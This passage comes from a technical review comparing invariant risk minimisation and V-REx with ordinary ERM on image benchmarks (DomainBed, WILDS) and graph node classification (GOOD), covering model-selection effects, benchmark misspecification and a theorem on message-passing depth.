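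Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into environments:

- *Colored MNIST* and *Rotated MNIST*, which turns the digits by between 0 and 75 degrees.
- *PACS*, seven kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- *VLCS*, five kinds of object in four older photo collections.
- *Office-Home*, 65 kinds of office item in four environments.
- *Terra Incognita*, wildlife pictures from four of the camera locations that Beery and colleagues studied.
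- *DomainNet*, pictures in styles such as clip art, sketches and infographics.

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each environment in turn, trained on the others, tested on the hidden one and averaged the accuracies. They tried 20 random settings of each method for each hidden environment. They ran the whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

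For the five datasets without digits, the DomainBed experiments used ResNet-50, a fairly large pretrained image network, and varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes. With these ordinary techniques, ERM outperformed every earlier published result in the comparison. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. Many specialised methods had therefore looked good partly because their ERM baselines were weak. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) interprets DomainBed similarly, attributing most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

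V-REx was not among the nine methods, but *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports results for it on four of the datasets. The table gives test accuracy, with settings chosen on the training environments.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |

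On six of the seven datasets, IRM's accuracy is within 1.3 points of ERM's. On PACS, the standard errors are 0.5 points for ERM and 1.1 for IRM. IRM did clearly worse on DomainNet, with 35.7% against ERM's 41.2%, which accounts for most of the difference between their averages over all seven datasets (66.0% for IRM and 67.0% for ERM).

### Choosing the settings without test data

The Colored MNIST row is the surprising one, because IRM had beaten ERM there by about 50 points in the original experiment. The main difference is how the experimenters chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to do this, and they compare three procedures:

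- *Training-environment validation.* Hold back 20% of each training environment, pool these parts, and keep the model that is most accurate on them.
- *Leave-one-environment-out.* For each setting, train several models, each without one of the training environments, and test each model on the environment it missed. Retrain on all of them with the setting that has the best average.
- *Test-environment validation.* Keep the model that is most accurate on held-back data from the hidden environment. They call this an "oracle" and do not accept it as valid benchmarking. To limit the advantage, they allow one look per setting, at the end of training.

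The table shows how much the choice matters. The last two columns average the separate results for the other six datasets.

| Settings chosen by | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Other six, ERM | Other six, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Test-environment validation | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

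IRM has a large advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST only when researchers use data from the test environment to select the model. Even then, it remains behind ERM on the other datasets.

The first row follows from how often colour and shape predict the label in Colored MNIST. When the hidden environment is the one where colour is wrong 90% of the time, colour is right 85% of the time on average in the two training environments, and shape is right 75% of the time. A network that follows colour therefore scores ten points higher on validation data from those environments than one that follows shape. If the penalty works in some of the 20 IRM runs and fails in others, choosing the run with the best validation accuracy selects one where it failed, and that network is right about 10% of the time in the test.

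The average is still 52% because DomainBed also hides each of the other two environments in turn. The training data then include the reversed environment, so colour predicts the label correctly in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples. Even ERM learns to use shape, which is correct 75% of the time. Two results of 75% and one of 10% average 53%, close to what all three methods achieved, whereas a network that always used shape would average 75%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports the same pattern, with high accuracy in two environments and poor accuracy in the reversed one.

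Leave-one-environment-out fails for a different reason. Only two environments remain for training, so each trial model is trained on just one, which gives IRM no advantage over ERM. Suppose colour is wrong 20% of the time in one remaining environment and 90% in the other. A model trained on the first follows colour and is right 10% of the time on the second. A model trained on the second learns the opposite of colour and is right 20% of the time on the first. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the procedure probably selects settings that prevent learning. That would give test accuracies near 50%, 50% and 10%, an average of 37%, which is close to the second row.

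This procedure would make more sense with more training environments, but only if they differed enough. In this example, shape scores higher than colour in a validation environment only if colour is wrong there more than 25% of the time. A team that had such an environment would also want to train on it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* reports that adding a training environment where colour is wrong 30% of the time left a large gap between worst-case and typical accuracy, while adding one where colour is wrong 80% of the time made the gap much smaller.

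Selecting by the penalised training loss rewards the use of colour less directly, but it brings back the problem of choosing λ, because losses with different values of λ are not comparable. This method also picked poor networks in Kamath and colleagues' experiments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute another suggestion to the V-REx paper, which is to tune the settings on a separate dataset for which all the environments are available. They point out that this works only if the two datasets are similar enough.

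### Real hospitals and cameras

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets whose environments come from real changes in place, time or population. In its experiments, IRM, CORAL and group DRO generally did not improve on ERM.

Model selection is a less likely explanation for this negative result than for DomainBed's, because the experimenters used a validation set from outside the training environments to decide when to stop training and to tune IRM's penalty weight. In the tumour dataset Camelyon17, for example, the training, validation and test data come from different hospitals.

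*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), which tests another variant of IRM on six of the datasets, gives their sizes. Three of them have environments defined by place or time:

| Dataset | Task | Training images | Training / validation / test environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue | 302,436 | 3 / 1 / 1 hospitals |
| FMoW | Land use from satellite images, 62 classes | 76,863 | 11 / 3 / 2 years |
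| iWildCam | Animal species, 186 classes | 129,809 | 243 / 32 / 48 camera locations |

The linear theory predicts that three hospitals are too few if tissue slides contain many spurious features. Having too few environments is a less convincing explanation for iWildCam, which has 243 training locations. But each location has only about 530 pictures on average, spread over as many as 186 classes, so any estimate of how the best classifier differs between two cameras must be very noisy.

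IRM did well on CivilComments, where the groups mentioned in the comments define the environments. However, *WILDS* attributes this to the implementation, which sampled the smaller groups more often. This reweighting might have given much of the gain without the penalty, as it did for the inferred environments on census data.

*WILDS* still expresses optimism, partly because most existing methods were designed for other problems. That is true of CORAL and group DRO, but IRM was designed for exactly this problem.

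### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons have found much the same as earlier ones. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives results for ResNet-50 on four DomainBed datasets, with settings chosen on the training environments. The last column shows results for DeiT-S/16, a small transformer, instead of ResNet-50.

| Dataset | ERM, ResNet-50 | IRM, ResNet-50 | ERM, DeiT-S/16 |
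|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.8% | 81.1% | 86.2% |
| Office-Home | 66.6% | 58.2% | 72.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 38.7% | 42.0% |
| DomainNet | 41.6% | 30.6% | 47.3% |

IRM is much further behind ERM here than in the original DomainBed study, where IRM reached 66.6% on Office-Home and 47.9% on Terra Incognita. ERM's figures are much closer to those it had in the original study. IRM's accuracy seems to depend more than ERM's on the details of training, which is a disadvantage for anyone without test data.

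*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also includes results for V-REx. On VLCS, accuracy was 77.5% for ERM, 78.5% for IRM and 78.3% for V-REx. On PACS, it was 85.5% for ERM, 83.5% for IRM and 84.9% for V-REx. IRM fell furthest behind ERM on cartoons (76.4% against 80.8%) and sketches (76.1% against 79.3%), the styles that differ most from photographs. An invariance method should help on these styles if the obstacle is a spurious feature that varies across the other styles.

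*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) again found no consistent improvement from IRM or V-REx. The two averaged 62.2% and 62.0% on PACS, and 56.1% and 55.9% on Office-Home. When the experimenters fine-tuned all of a smaller network, ResNet-18, and tested it on the photographs in PACS, ERM reached 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They attribute this to the similarity between those photographs and the pretraining images, which leaves little for the training objective to improve.

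Large pretrained models raise accuracy much further. CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions, can classify pictures from the names of the classes alone. According to *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (2025), it reaches 96.1% on PACS, 82.5% on VLCS and 82.1% on Office-Home without any training on these datasets. ERM with ResNet-50 had reached 85.7%, 77.4% and 67.5%. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), only a linear classifier was trained on CLIP's features, using ordinary ERM on pooled data. With the largest CLIP model tested, it reached 98.6% on PACS, which leaves so few errors that any method would struggle to show an advantage.

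Fine-tuning can still help. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average over five benchmarks of 70.3% for CLIP without fine-tuning, 74.3% with ERM, and about 79% with its own method, which merges models trained on different environments. IRM is one of the baselines, but the merging method, which improved most on ERM, does not rely on an invariance penalty. Environment labels may therefore remain useful for large models even if IRM and V-REx are not the best way to use them.

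These scores should be read with some caution, because a model pretrained on a huge collection of web images has probably seen many cartoons and sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticised DomainBed for not dealing explicitly with pretrained weights, which can leak information about a supposedly unseen environment. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) adds that existing benchmarks have too few classes and examples to test models like CLIP properly. Pretraining has also not solved every dataset, since the transformer in the table above raised ERM's accuracy on three datasets but lowered it by five points on the wildlife cameras.

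### Do the benchmarks contain a correlation that reverses?

Defenders of invariance methods can reply that these benchmarks do not test what the methods are designed to do. If colour is wrong on 20% of the test images instead of 90%, a model that follows colour is right 80% of the time and one that follows shape is right 75% of the time. IRM would then score five percentage points lower because it follows shape, as intended.

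Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised a version of this doubt themselves. They note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the distribution of images but probably not the relation between image and label, so a cartoon of a dog is still labelled as a dog. Under this kind of change, called covariate shift, invariance adds little to ERM if the model can learn the true relation. They also ask why a network trained on photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons, when it would be easier to collect a few labelled cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic task.

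In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) test whether benchmarks can reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on new data from the training environments are also more accurate in the test environment, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Colored MNIST shows the opposite pattern, with ERM doing better than IRM in training but far worse in the test environment. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark that still shows accuracy on the line is therefore *misspecified* for detecting this reliance, as their audit found most of the leading datasets to be.

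Stanford HAI's account of this work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives a medical example of what such benchmarks can miss. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to rely on the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it could miss the condition in untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. A test set with the usual share of treated patients would hide this error.

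Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden failures inside existing benchmarks in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. They then used some of the models to search for subsets of these examples on which models with higher accuracy in the training environments did worse, and used others to check the result.

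| Dataset | Correlation on the full test set | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.86 | 55,000 of 71,433 images |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 images |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 images |

The X-ray subset seems too large to be an accident of the search, although a search for negative correlations will tend to find some. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the subsets found by the search are not simply the hardest or worst-labelled examples. The small subset in PACS is consistent with the view that this dataset has little for an invariance method to correct.

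But a negative correlation does not prove that a spurious feature is responsible. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can also cause one, and that more data may not remove it. The subset experiment also varied the models' architecture, pretraining and settings to study how accuracy in one environment relates to accuracy in another. It does not show that IRM or V-REx would have done better on the difficult subsets.

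Models like CLIP had positive correlations even on these subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The model may have seen both sets of images during pretraining, or neither, so the comparison no longer separates training conditions from test conditions.

A reasonable objection to this defence is that a correlation should not count as spurious if it helps on average across realistic test data. A company that cares only about average accuracy, and expects next year's data to resemble the benchmark, has no reason to give up a useful clue. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that averages can hide harm to particular groups, such as the patients with pleural conditions in their X-ray data. So the choice of benchmark depends partly on whose errors matter, and comparing average accuracies cannot settle that.

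### Results that test the theory

Testing whether the penalties remove spurious features requires training environments that meet the two conditions described earlier, and a known spurious feature whose relation to the label changes substantially in the test data. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* compares datasets that meet these conditions by construction with others that may not.

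It also replaces the single test environment with 19, in which the strength of the spurious correlation varies in small steps. On Colored MNIST, colour is wrong between 5% and 95% of the time. This matters because a method can do well in the reversed environment and worse elsewhere. IRM games beat IRMv1 when colour was wrong 90% of the time, but did worse when it was wrong less than 40% of the time and had a lower average accuracy (65.7% against 67.1%). With smaller training batches, IRMv1's average rose to 68.3%, and the gap between its best and worst environments fell from 3.4 points to 2.0. ERM's gap was 90.7 points.

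The next table gives average accuracy for five other datasets, with the gap between the best and worst test environments in brackets. Colored-Object pairs objects with colours, and CIFAR-MNIST pairs small photographs with irrelevant digits. The CelebA task is to recognise smiling faces, and the experimenters controlled how strongly hair colour predicts a smile.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
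| Colored-Object | 41.1% (86.4) | 64.4% (4.2) | 63.4% (5.4) |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4% (85.5) | 61.5% (7.2) | 62.3% (5.6) |
| CelebA | 72.4% (10.7) | 72.5% (10.2) | 72.3% (10.3) |
| VLCS | 63.2% (12.4) | 62.7% (12.7) | 63.2% (12.9) |
| PACS | 70.0% (14.3) | 68.9% (15.0) | 69.4% (15.3) |

The first two rows support the theory. ERM's accuracy varies by more than 85 points depending on the strength of the spurious correlation, and both penalties remove most of that variation. These experiments used ResNet-18 on images more complex than digits, so the effect is not limited to toy networks. But the experimenters built the correlations into the data, so the results do not show how often similar correlations occur in real data.

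The results on VLCS and PACS test whether the penalties are useful in practice. Nobody has established that a particular spurious feature reverses between the environments in these datasets, so a tie with ERM does not refute the claim that the penalties can remove one. But it does suggest that a team with similar photographs is unlikely to gain enough from the penalties to justify tuning them. The *WILDS* results are also mainly about usefulness, but they are stronger evidence because hospitals and ecologists actually face those environments.

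CelebA falls between these cases. The experimenters knew and controlled the spurious feature, but ERM's accuracy varied by only 10.7 points, so the network apparently relied on hair colour much less than it relied on colour in Colored-Object. The penalties therefore had less to correct, but IRMv1 and V-REx still reduced the gap by only about half a point. This suggests that they have trouble with a moderate spurious correlation in realistic images.

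## Why do IRM and V-REx gain so little in node classification on a single graph?

In node classification, a predictor labels the individual nodes of one network, such as the papers in a citation network. IRM and V-REx usually score within about a point of ERM on this task. The main theoretical explanation is that a graph network has to learn both which features to rely on and how far from each node to gather information, and neither penalty reliably determines that distance. The gains on benchmarks may also be small simply because the training environments differ too little.

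### Labelling the papers in a citation network

A *graph* consists of nodes and the links between them. In a citation network, each paper is a node and each citation is a link. A node's features describe the words in the paper, and its label might be the paper's subject. A model learns from the labelled papers and predicts the labels of the others. The links help because papers tend to cite work on related subjects.

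A *graph neural network* uses the links through *message passing*, in which each layer computes a new representation for every node from the node's own representation and those of its neighbours. After one layer, a paper's representation depends on the papers it cites or that cite it, and after three layers, it depends on everything within three steps. A node's *ego-graph* consists of the node and its neighbours up to a given number of steps away. A graph convolutional network (GCN) combines neighbours with fixed weights, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each one.

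In the image experiments, each picture was a separate example with a recorded environment. A citation network is a single graph whose nodes depend on each other. *GraphIFE* (2025), a paper on graphs with very unequal class sizes, contrasts this with classifying whole graphs, such as molecules, where each graph is often treated as an independent example. Nodes also often lack environment labels.

The dependence between nodes makes the penalties harder to estimate. Two papers that cite the same paper share part of their input, so 10,000 linked papers probably give a less precise estimate of a model's risk than 10,000 separate images. The unbiased version of the IRMv1 penalty multiplies slopes from two independent batches, but two batches of papers from one graph may not be independent, because they can share neighbours.

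### Dividing one graph into environments

To use IRM or V-REx on a single graph, someone has to sort its nodes into environments. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, built a benchmark that does this for five node-level datasets:

- *Arxiv*: computer-science papers in 40 subject areas, divided by publication year or by degree, which is a node's number of links.
- *Cora*: scientific papers in 70 classes, divided by degree or by the variety of words in the paper.
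- *Twitch*: gamers linked by friendship, divided by language. The task is to predict whether a user streams mature content.
- *WebKB*: university web pages in five classes, divided by university.
- *CBAS*: an artificial graph made by attaching 80 small house-shaped patterns to a base of 300 nodes, divided by a colour given to each node. The task is to predict a node's position in a house, or that it belongs to the base.

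A split by time tests whether a network trained on papers from some years works on papers from other years, when vocabulary and research fashions may differ. A split by degree tests whether it works on papers with many more or far fewer citation links than those in training. A split by topic would make little sense on Arxiv because the topic is the label, and IRM has no solution when the environments are the labels.

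Degree may also be an unsafe way to divide the data, because Peters and colleagues' rule excludes dividing it by anything that the label affects. Even if a paper's popularity should not determine its class, as Gui and colleagues reason, the class may affect the popularity, since some fields cite more than others.

The environments also stay connected, because GOOD divides the nodes but keeps the edges between them. A 2015 paper can therefore receive messages from the 2010 papers it cites, even if the two years belong to different environments. This partly mixes the environments and shrinks the differences that both penalties rely on.

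Each division in GOOD comes in two versions. In the covariate-shift version, the training and test nodes come from different ranges of the dividing variable, such as different years. In the concept-shift version, the benchmark selects nodes so that the dividing variable predicts the label in training but relates to it differently in the test set. For instance, papers with few links might mostly have one group of labels in training and another in the test set.

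### What the benchmark found

Gui and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN with each method. They chose λ from a short list, using validation nodes from outside the training environments. The table gives test scores in per cent.

| Dataset and division | Covariate shift: ERM | IRM | V-REx | Concept shift: ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arxiv, time | 71.08 | 71.04 | 71.12 | 67.32 | 67.41 | 67.37 |
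| Arxiv, degree | 58.91 | 58.98 | 58.99 | 62.99 | 62.97 | 63.00 |
| Cora, word | 64.86 | 64.77 | 64.80 | 64.60 | 64.60 | 64.57 |
| Cora, degree | 56.30 | 56.28 | 56.30 | 60.54 | 61.23 | 60.58 |
| Twitch, language | 48.95 | 47.21 | 48.99 | 57.32 | 59.17 | 57.37 |
| WebKB, university | 14.29 | 13.49 | 14.29 | 27.83 | 27.52 | 27.83 |
| CBAS, colour | 76.00 | 76.00 | 77.14 | 82.36 | 83.21 | 82.86 |

IRM is within a point of ERM on every dataset except Twitch, where it loses 1.7 points under one kind of shift and gains 1.9 under the other. V-REx is within 0.1 points of ERM on every dataset except CBAS. Its largest gain there is 1.14 points, which is less than one more correct prediction on the 70 test nodes.

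On WebKB under concept shift, V-REx and ERM also both score 65.00% on new pages from the training environments, so the penalty selected in validation probably had almost no effect on the network.

The ties occur even though ERM leaves room for improvement. On Arxiv divided by degree, under covariate shift, ERM scores 77.5% on new papers from the training environments and 58.9% on the test papers. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because a paper with few links gives the network less information. On Arxiv divided by time, the corresponding gap is only 1.6 points, so no method could gain much by closing it.

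### A second test, with attention networks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, repeated the comparison on Arxiv, Cora, CBAS and WebKB, using GATs and GCNs with three layers and averaging three runs per split. IRM and V-REx presumably received environment labels, since GOOD supplies them and the paper defines both objectives over the training environments. The first four rows of the table average accuracy over six divisions of the data.

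| Data and network | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, GAT | 57.74% | 57.59% | 58.46% |
| Concept shift, GAT | 59.57% | 59.46% | 59.83% |
| Covariate shift, GCN | 57.52% | 57.12% | 57.62% |
| Concept shift, GCN | 60.75% | 60.84% | 60.98% |
| Toy graph | 33.6% | 34.9% | 33.9% |

The largest gain in the first four rows is 0.72 points, for V-REx with a GAT under covariate shift. Nearly all of it comes from the two smallest datasets. V-REx correctly classified about three more of the 126 test pages in WebKB than ERM, and one more of the 70 test nodes in CBAS. On WebKB, the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was 8 points. Without WebKB, V-REx would fall slightly behind ERM under concept shift.

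The toy graph has four classes, so random guessing would score 25%. Each node has two stable and two spurious features. Each class's average spurious features rotate by 90 degrees from the first training environment to the second, and by another 90 degrees in the test environment. If the nodes had no links, any linear combination that included the spurious features would relate to the label differently in the two training environments, so two environments would be enough for IRM.

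A shortage of environments therefore probably doesn't explain why IRM gains only 1.3 points on the toy graph. But the network may explain the low scores of all three methods. Each node's features depend only on its own class, while the one-layer GCN used for this test also mixes in the neighbours' features. A classifier that ignored the links and used only the stable features could reach 71% accuracy.

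### The causal model on a graph

Wang and colleagues explain these results with a model that resembles the three-variable model, but places the variables on a graph:

- Y = ÃᵏX₁ + noise
- X₂ = ÃᵐY + noise + ε

Every node has a stable feature X₁, a spurious feature X₂ and a number Y to predict. Multiplying by Ã once combines each node's value with those of its neighbours. A node's Y therefore depends on the X₁ values of all nodes within k steps. The disturbance ε differs between environments and changes how X₂ relates to Y. The links between nodes, and so Ã, can also differ between environments.

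The network's prediction is

θ₁ · (X₁ after s rounds of mixing) + θ₂ · (X₂ after some number of rounds).

The weights in the network's lower layers determine the number of rounds, s. The correct solution is θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0 and s = k, so the network has to learn both the stable feature and the right number of rounds.

They first prove that both methods can succeed when there is no graph. The model is then Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise + ε, and the prediction is θ₁X₁ + θ₂X₂. A simple case shows why. Let X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, and let ε have variance v, which differs between environments. The slope that IRMv1 penalises is

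θ₁² + 2θ₁θ₂ + (3 + v)θ₂² − θ₁ − 2θ₂,

and the risk that V-REx compares is

(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)² + (1 + v)θ₂².

In both formulas, only vθ₂² depends on the environment. If two environments have different v, their slopes can both be zero only if θ₂ = 0, and their risks can be equal only if θ₂ = 0. Minimising the average risk then gives θ₁ = 1.

### The wrong depth can look invariant

On the graph, setting θ₂ to zero is no longer enough. The IRMv1 slope is then zero only if θ₁ is zero or equals

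⟨ÃᵏX₁, ÃˢX₁⟩ / ⟨ÃˢX₁, ÃˢX₁⟩,

where the angle brackets mean "multiply the two values at each node and add up the results". If s = k, this ratio is 1 in every environment. Otherwise it depends on the pattern of links, so a rule that uses only the stable feature can still fail the invariance test.

For example, suppose the true depth is k = 2 but the network mixes only once. X₁ varies independently between papers, and X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 1. In the first environment, the papers form a long ring and each has two neighbours. In the second, they form a large square grid and each has four. One round of mixing averages a paper's value with its neighbours' values. The best θ₁ is then 7/9, or 0.78, on the ring and 13/25, or 0.52, on the grid. Because these values differ, a one-round network can satisfy IRM's constraint only by always predicting zero or by using X₂.

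V-REx has the opposite problem in this example, because it accepts a rule with the wrong depth. The table gives the mean squared error in each environment.

| Rule, using X₁ only | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of mixing, θ₁ = 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One round of mixing, θ₁ = 0.59 | 1.045 | 1.045 |
| Always zero | 1.235 | 1.098 |

The first two rules both have zero variance, so the V-REx penalty is the same for both. Only their average risk, which differs by 0.045, favours the right depth. A network that uses one round leaves part of Y unexplained. The spurious feature X₂ depends on Y and can supply some of the missing information, so the network is more likely to rely on it.

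A third environment would break the tie, but only by a small amount. If it is a cubic lattice in which each paper has six neighbours, the one-round rule's error is 1.037. The variance of the rule's error across the three environments is then about 0.00001, so λ would have to be in the thousands for the variance penalty to match the 0.045 difference in average risk.

### What the theorem proves

In their main theorem, Wang and colleagues prove that, on the graph, the IRMv1 and V-REx objectives do not have a unique solution for the network's weights, and that some solutions use the spurious feature (θ₂ ≠ 0). For V-REx, θ₂ = 0 is also a solution, but training is not guaranteed to reach it. For IRMv1, the invariant solution is unavailable if the network has converged to certain wrong depths. They prove similar results for a covariate-shift version of the model, in which X₂ has no relation to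 Y.

They argue that training may fail to correct the depth because the penalties constrain the lower layers too little. At the settings they describe, the equations for the lower-layer weights hold automatically once the equations for θ₁ and θ₂ do. A GAT can represent different depths, but by this argument neither penalty constrains it enough to learn the right one. A GCN with a fixed depth cannot learn the true relation if it has the wrong number of layers. Their method, CIA, also requires nodes of the same class to have similar representations in different environments.

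The theorem is weaker than its informal summary, that both methods "will use spurious features on graphs". The formal versions analyse each penalty alone, without the average risk that both objectives include. In the example above, the average risk is lower at the right depth. The theorem also doesn't show that training usually finds the bad solutions, only that they exist.

One step of the proof also looks wrong, because it treats the derivative of the stable branch's output with respect to each lower-layer weight as equal to that output. A layer computes a × (the neighbours' part) + b × (the node's own part), so the derivative with respect to a contains only the neighbours' part. A network at the wrong depth might therefore still receive a training signal to change its depth. The V-REx example doesn't depend on this step, because a variance at its minimum of zero has zero gradient with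 respect to every weight.

### Does depth matter on real graphs?

Wang and colleagues also trained GCNs with different numbers of layers to estimate how far the true relation reaches in real data. In most cases, four layers or fewer gave the best accuracy. The next table compares the effect of depth with the effect of the penalties on Cora, split by node degree.

| Training | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
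|---|---|---|
| GCN, one layer | 59.04% | 62.88% |
| GCN, three layers, ERM | 55.78% | 60.24% |
| GCN, three layers, IRM | 55.77% | 61.23% |
| GCN, three layers, V-REx | 55.97% | 60.69% |

Removing two layers raised accuracy by about three points, while either penalty raised it by one point at most. Under covariate shift, three-layer GATs reached only 55.07% with IRM and 55.34% with V-REx, about the same as the three-layer GCNs, even though a GAT could in principle reduce the influence of distant neighbours by itself.

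This fits the claim that depth matters and that the penalties do not select the right depth, but it doesn't prove it, because removing layers also makes a network smaller and easier to train. Shallower networks are not always better either. On Arxiv divided by degree, four layers worked best under both kinds of shift.

### Too few environments, or penalties that miss the depth?

The theorem takes the environments as given and treats the penalties as averages over them, so it does not show that IRM and V-REx fail on graphs because environments are scarce. If it is right, both methods could fail even with complete and correct environment labels. Collecting more environments would help only if their link patterns differed enough for the penalties to rule out the wrong depths, as the cubic lattice's did by a small margin.

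In the benchmark results, by contrast, poor environments could explain many of the ties. Gui and colleagues deliberately gave the training environments in their concept-shift splits similar correlations between the dividing variable and the label, because mixing very different correlations would weaken the spurious relation they wanted ERM to learn. In *Motif*, one of their datasets of whole graphs, the spurious pattern goes with the label 99%, 97% and 95% of the time in the three training environments, and is unrelated to it in the test data. With differences this small, the penalties probably need a very large λ, as in the two-bit model.

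Wang and colleagues tried values of λ only up to 100 for IRM and 1,000 for V-REx, far below the best-performing value in the original Colored MNIST experiment. These values are not directly comparable because the data, losses and networks differ, but the penalties on the graphs may have been too small to matter. That would be a tuning problem, separate from the theorem, which concerns solutions that a larger λ does not rule out.

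IRM and V-REx also gain little on GOOD's version of Colored MNIST, in which each digit is a separate graph. The examples do not depend on each other, so dependence between nodes cannot explain the result. Colour is correlated with the digit in training and unrelated to it in the test. Under this concept shift, ERM scored 42.9%, IRM 42.8% and V-REx 43.3%, although all three scored 90% on new digits from the training environments. Similar training environments and the lack of the label noise that the original Colored MNIST added could both contribute to the small differences between methods.

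Both penalties did better on some other whole-graph tasks. On Motif, under covariate shift in the type of base graph, V-REx scored 71.5%, IRM 70.7% and ERM 68.7%. On sentences represented as grammar trees, IRM beat ERM by five points under concept shift. But both penalties scored at least three points below ERM on molecules divided by size, also under concept shift. Across all 34 shifted splits in GOOD, V-REx was the best of the ten methods on 7 and IRM on 3. Gui and colleagues found V-REx strongest under covariate shift on whole graphs.

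Outside graphs, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* argues that the penalties in many IRM variants are highly sensitive to limited diversity among the environments and to networks with too many parameters. Either problem could affect a graph network trained on a few hundred web pages. Under covariate shift, WebKB has only 244 training pages to split among the environments, so sampling noise could also dominate the penalties.

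Poorly chosen environments may not preserve the stable relation between features and label. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) notes that graph methods based on IRM require well-defined environments. GOOD's concept-shift splits select nodes partly by their labels, which can change how the stable features relate to the label. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the stable features fully determine the label. This assumption holds by design in CBAS, but seems doubtful for papers sorted into 70 classes.

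GOOD fixes the training environments for each split, so these results cannot show how accuracy depends on their number or quality. A more informative experiment would keep one graph, one network and one test set, and vary only the environments. For example, it could divide the older papers in Arxiv into two, five or ten periods, or vary how strongly an added spurious feature differs between periods. Repeating the experiment with several fixed depths and a wide range of λ would help separate the explanations. If IRM and V-REx improved with more varied environments at every depth, a scarcity of environments would be the more likely cause. If they improved only at the right depth, that would support Wang and colleagues' explanation.

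## Can graph methods generate or replace the missing environments?

Graph methods can generate altered copies of a single graph, but there is little evidence that these copies can replace real environments. In the closest comparison, the same penalty worked better with real environments than with altered copies. A method that replaces environment labels with assumptions about each node's neighbourhood did even better, although its gains on the largest dataset were less than one point.

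### Editing one graph into several

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, proposed explore-to-extrapolate risk minimisation (EERM), which needs only one labelled graph and no environment labels. EERM creates several *virtual environments*, which are copies of the training graph with some links added or removed. The nodes keep their features and labels. Each copy comes from its own *graph editor*, which has an adjustable score for every pair of nodes. Training repeats four steps:

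1. Each editor turns its scores into probabilities and draws a fixed number of partners for each node. If the two nodes have a link, the editor removes it, and if they have none, it adds one.
2. The node classifier, a graph neural network, makes predictions on all K edited copies, which gives K risks.
3. The editors' scores change to increase the variance of those risks. A link is either present or absent, so there is no gradient to follow. EERM instead uses a reinforcement-learning rule that makes an edit more likely if it came with a high variance.
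4. After several rounds of editing, the classifier's weights change to reduce

Var(R¹, …, R^K) + β · (average of R¹, …, R^K).

Dividing this by β gives the V-REx objective with λ = 1/β. EERM is therefore V-REx applied to environments that make the V-REx penalty as large as possible. EIIL also searches for environments with a large penalty, but it regroups existing examples instead of changing the inputs as EERM does.

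### What the guarantee covers

Wu and colleagues make two main assumptions. First, some summary of each node's ego-graph determines the label up to independent noise, in the same way in every environment. Second, the relation between the rest of the ego-graph and the label can change arbitrarily. They prove that a representation has the lowest worst-case risk if it makes the label independent of the environment and carries as much information about the label as possible. They also prove a bound on the error in a new environment, provided the representation leaves out the same amount of information about the label there as in training.

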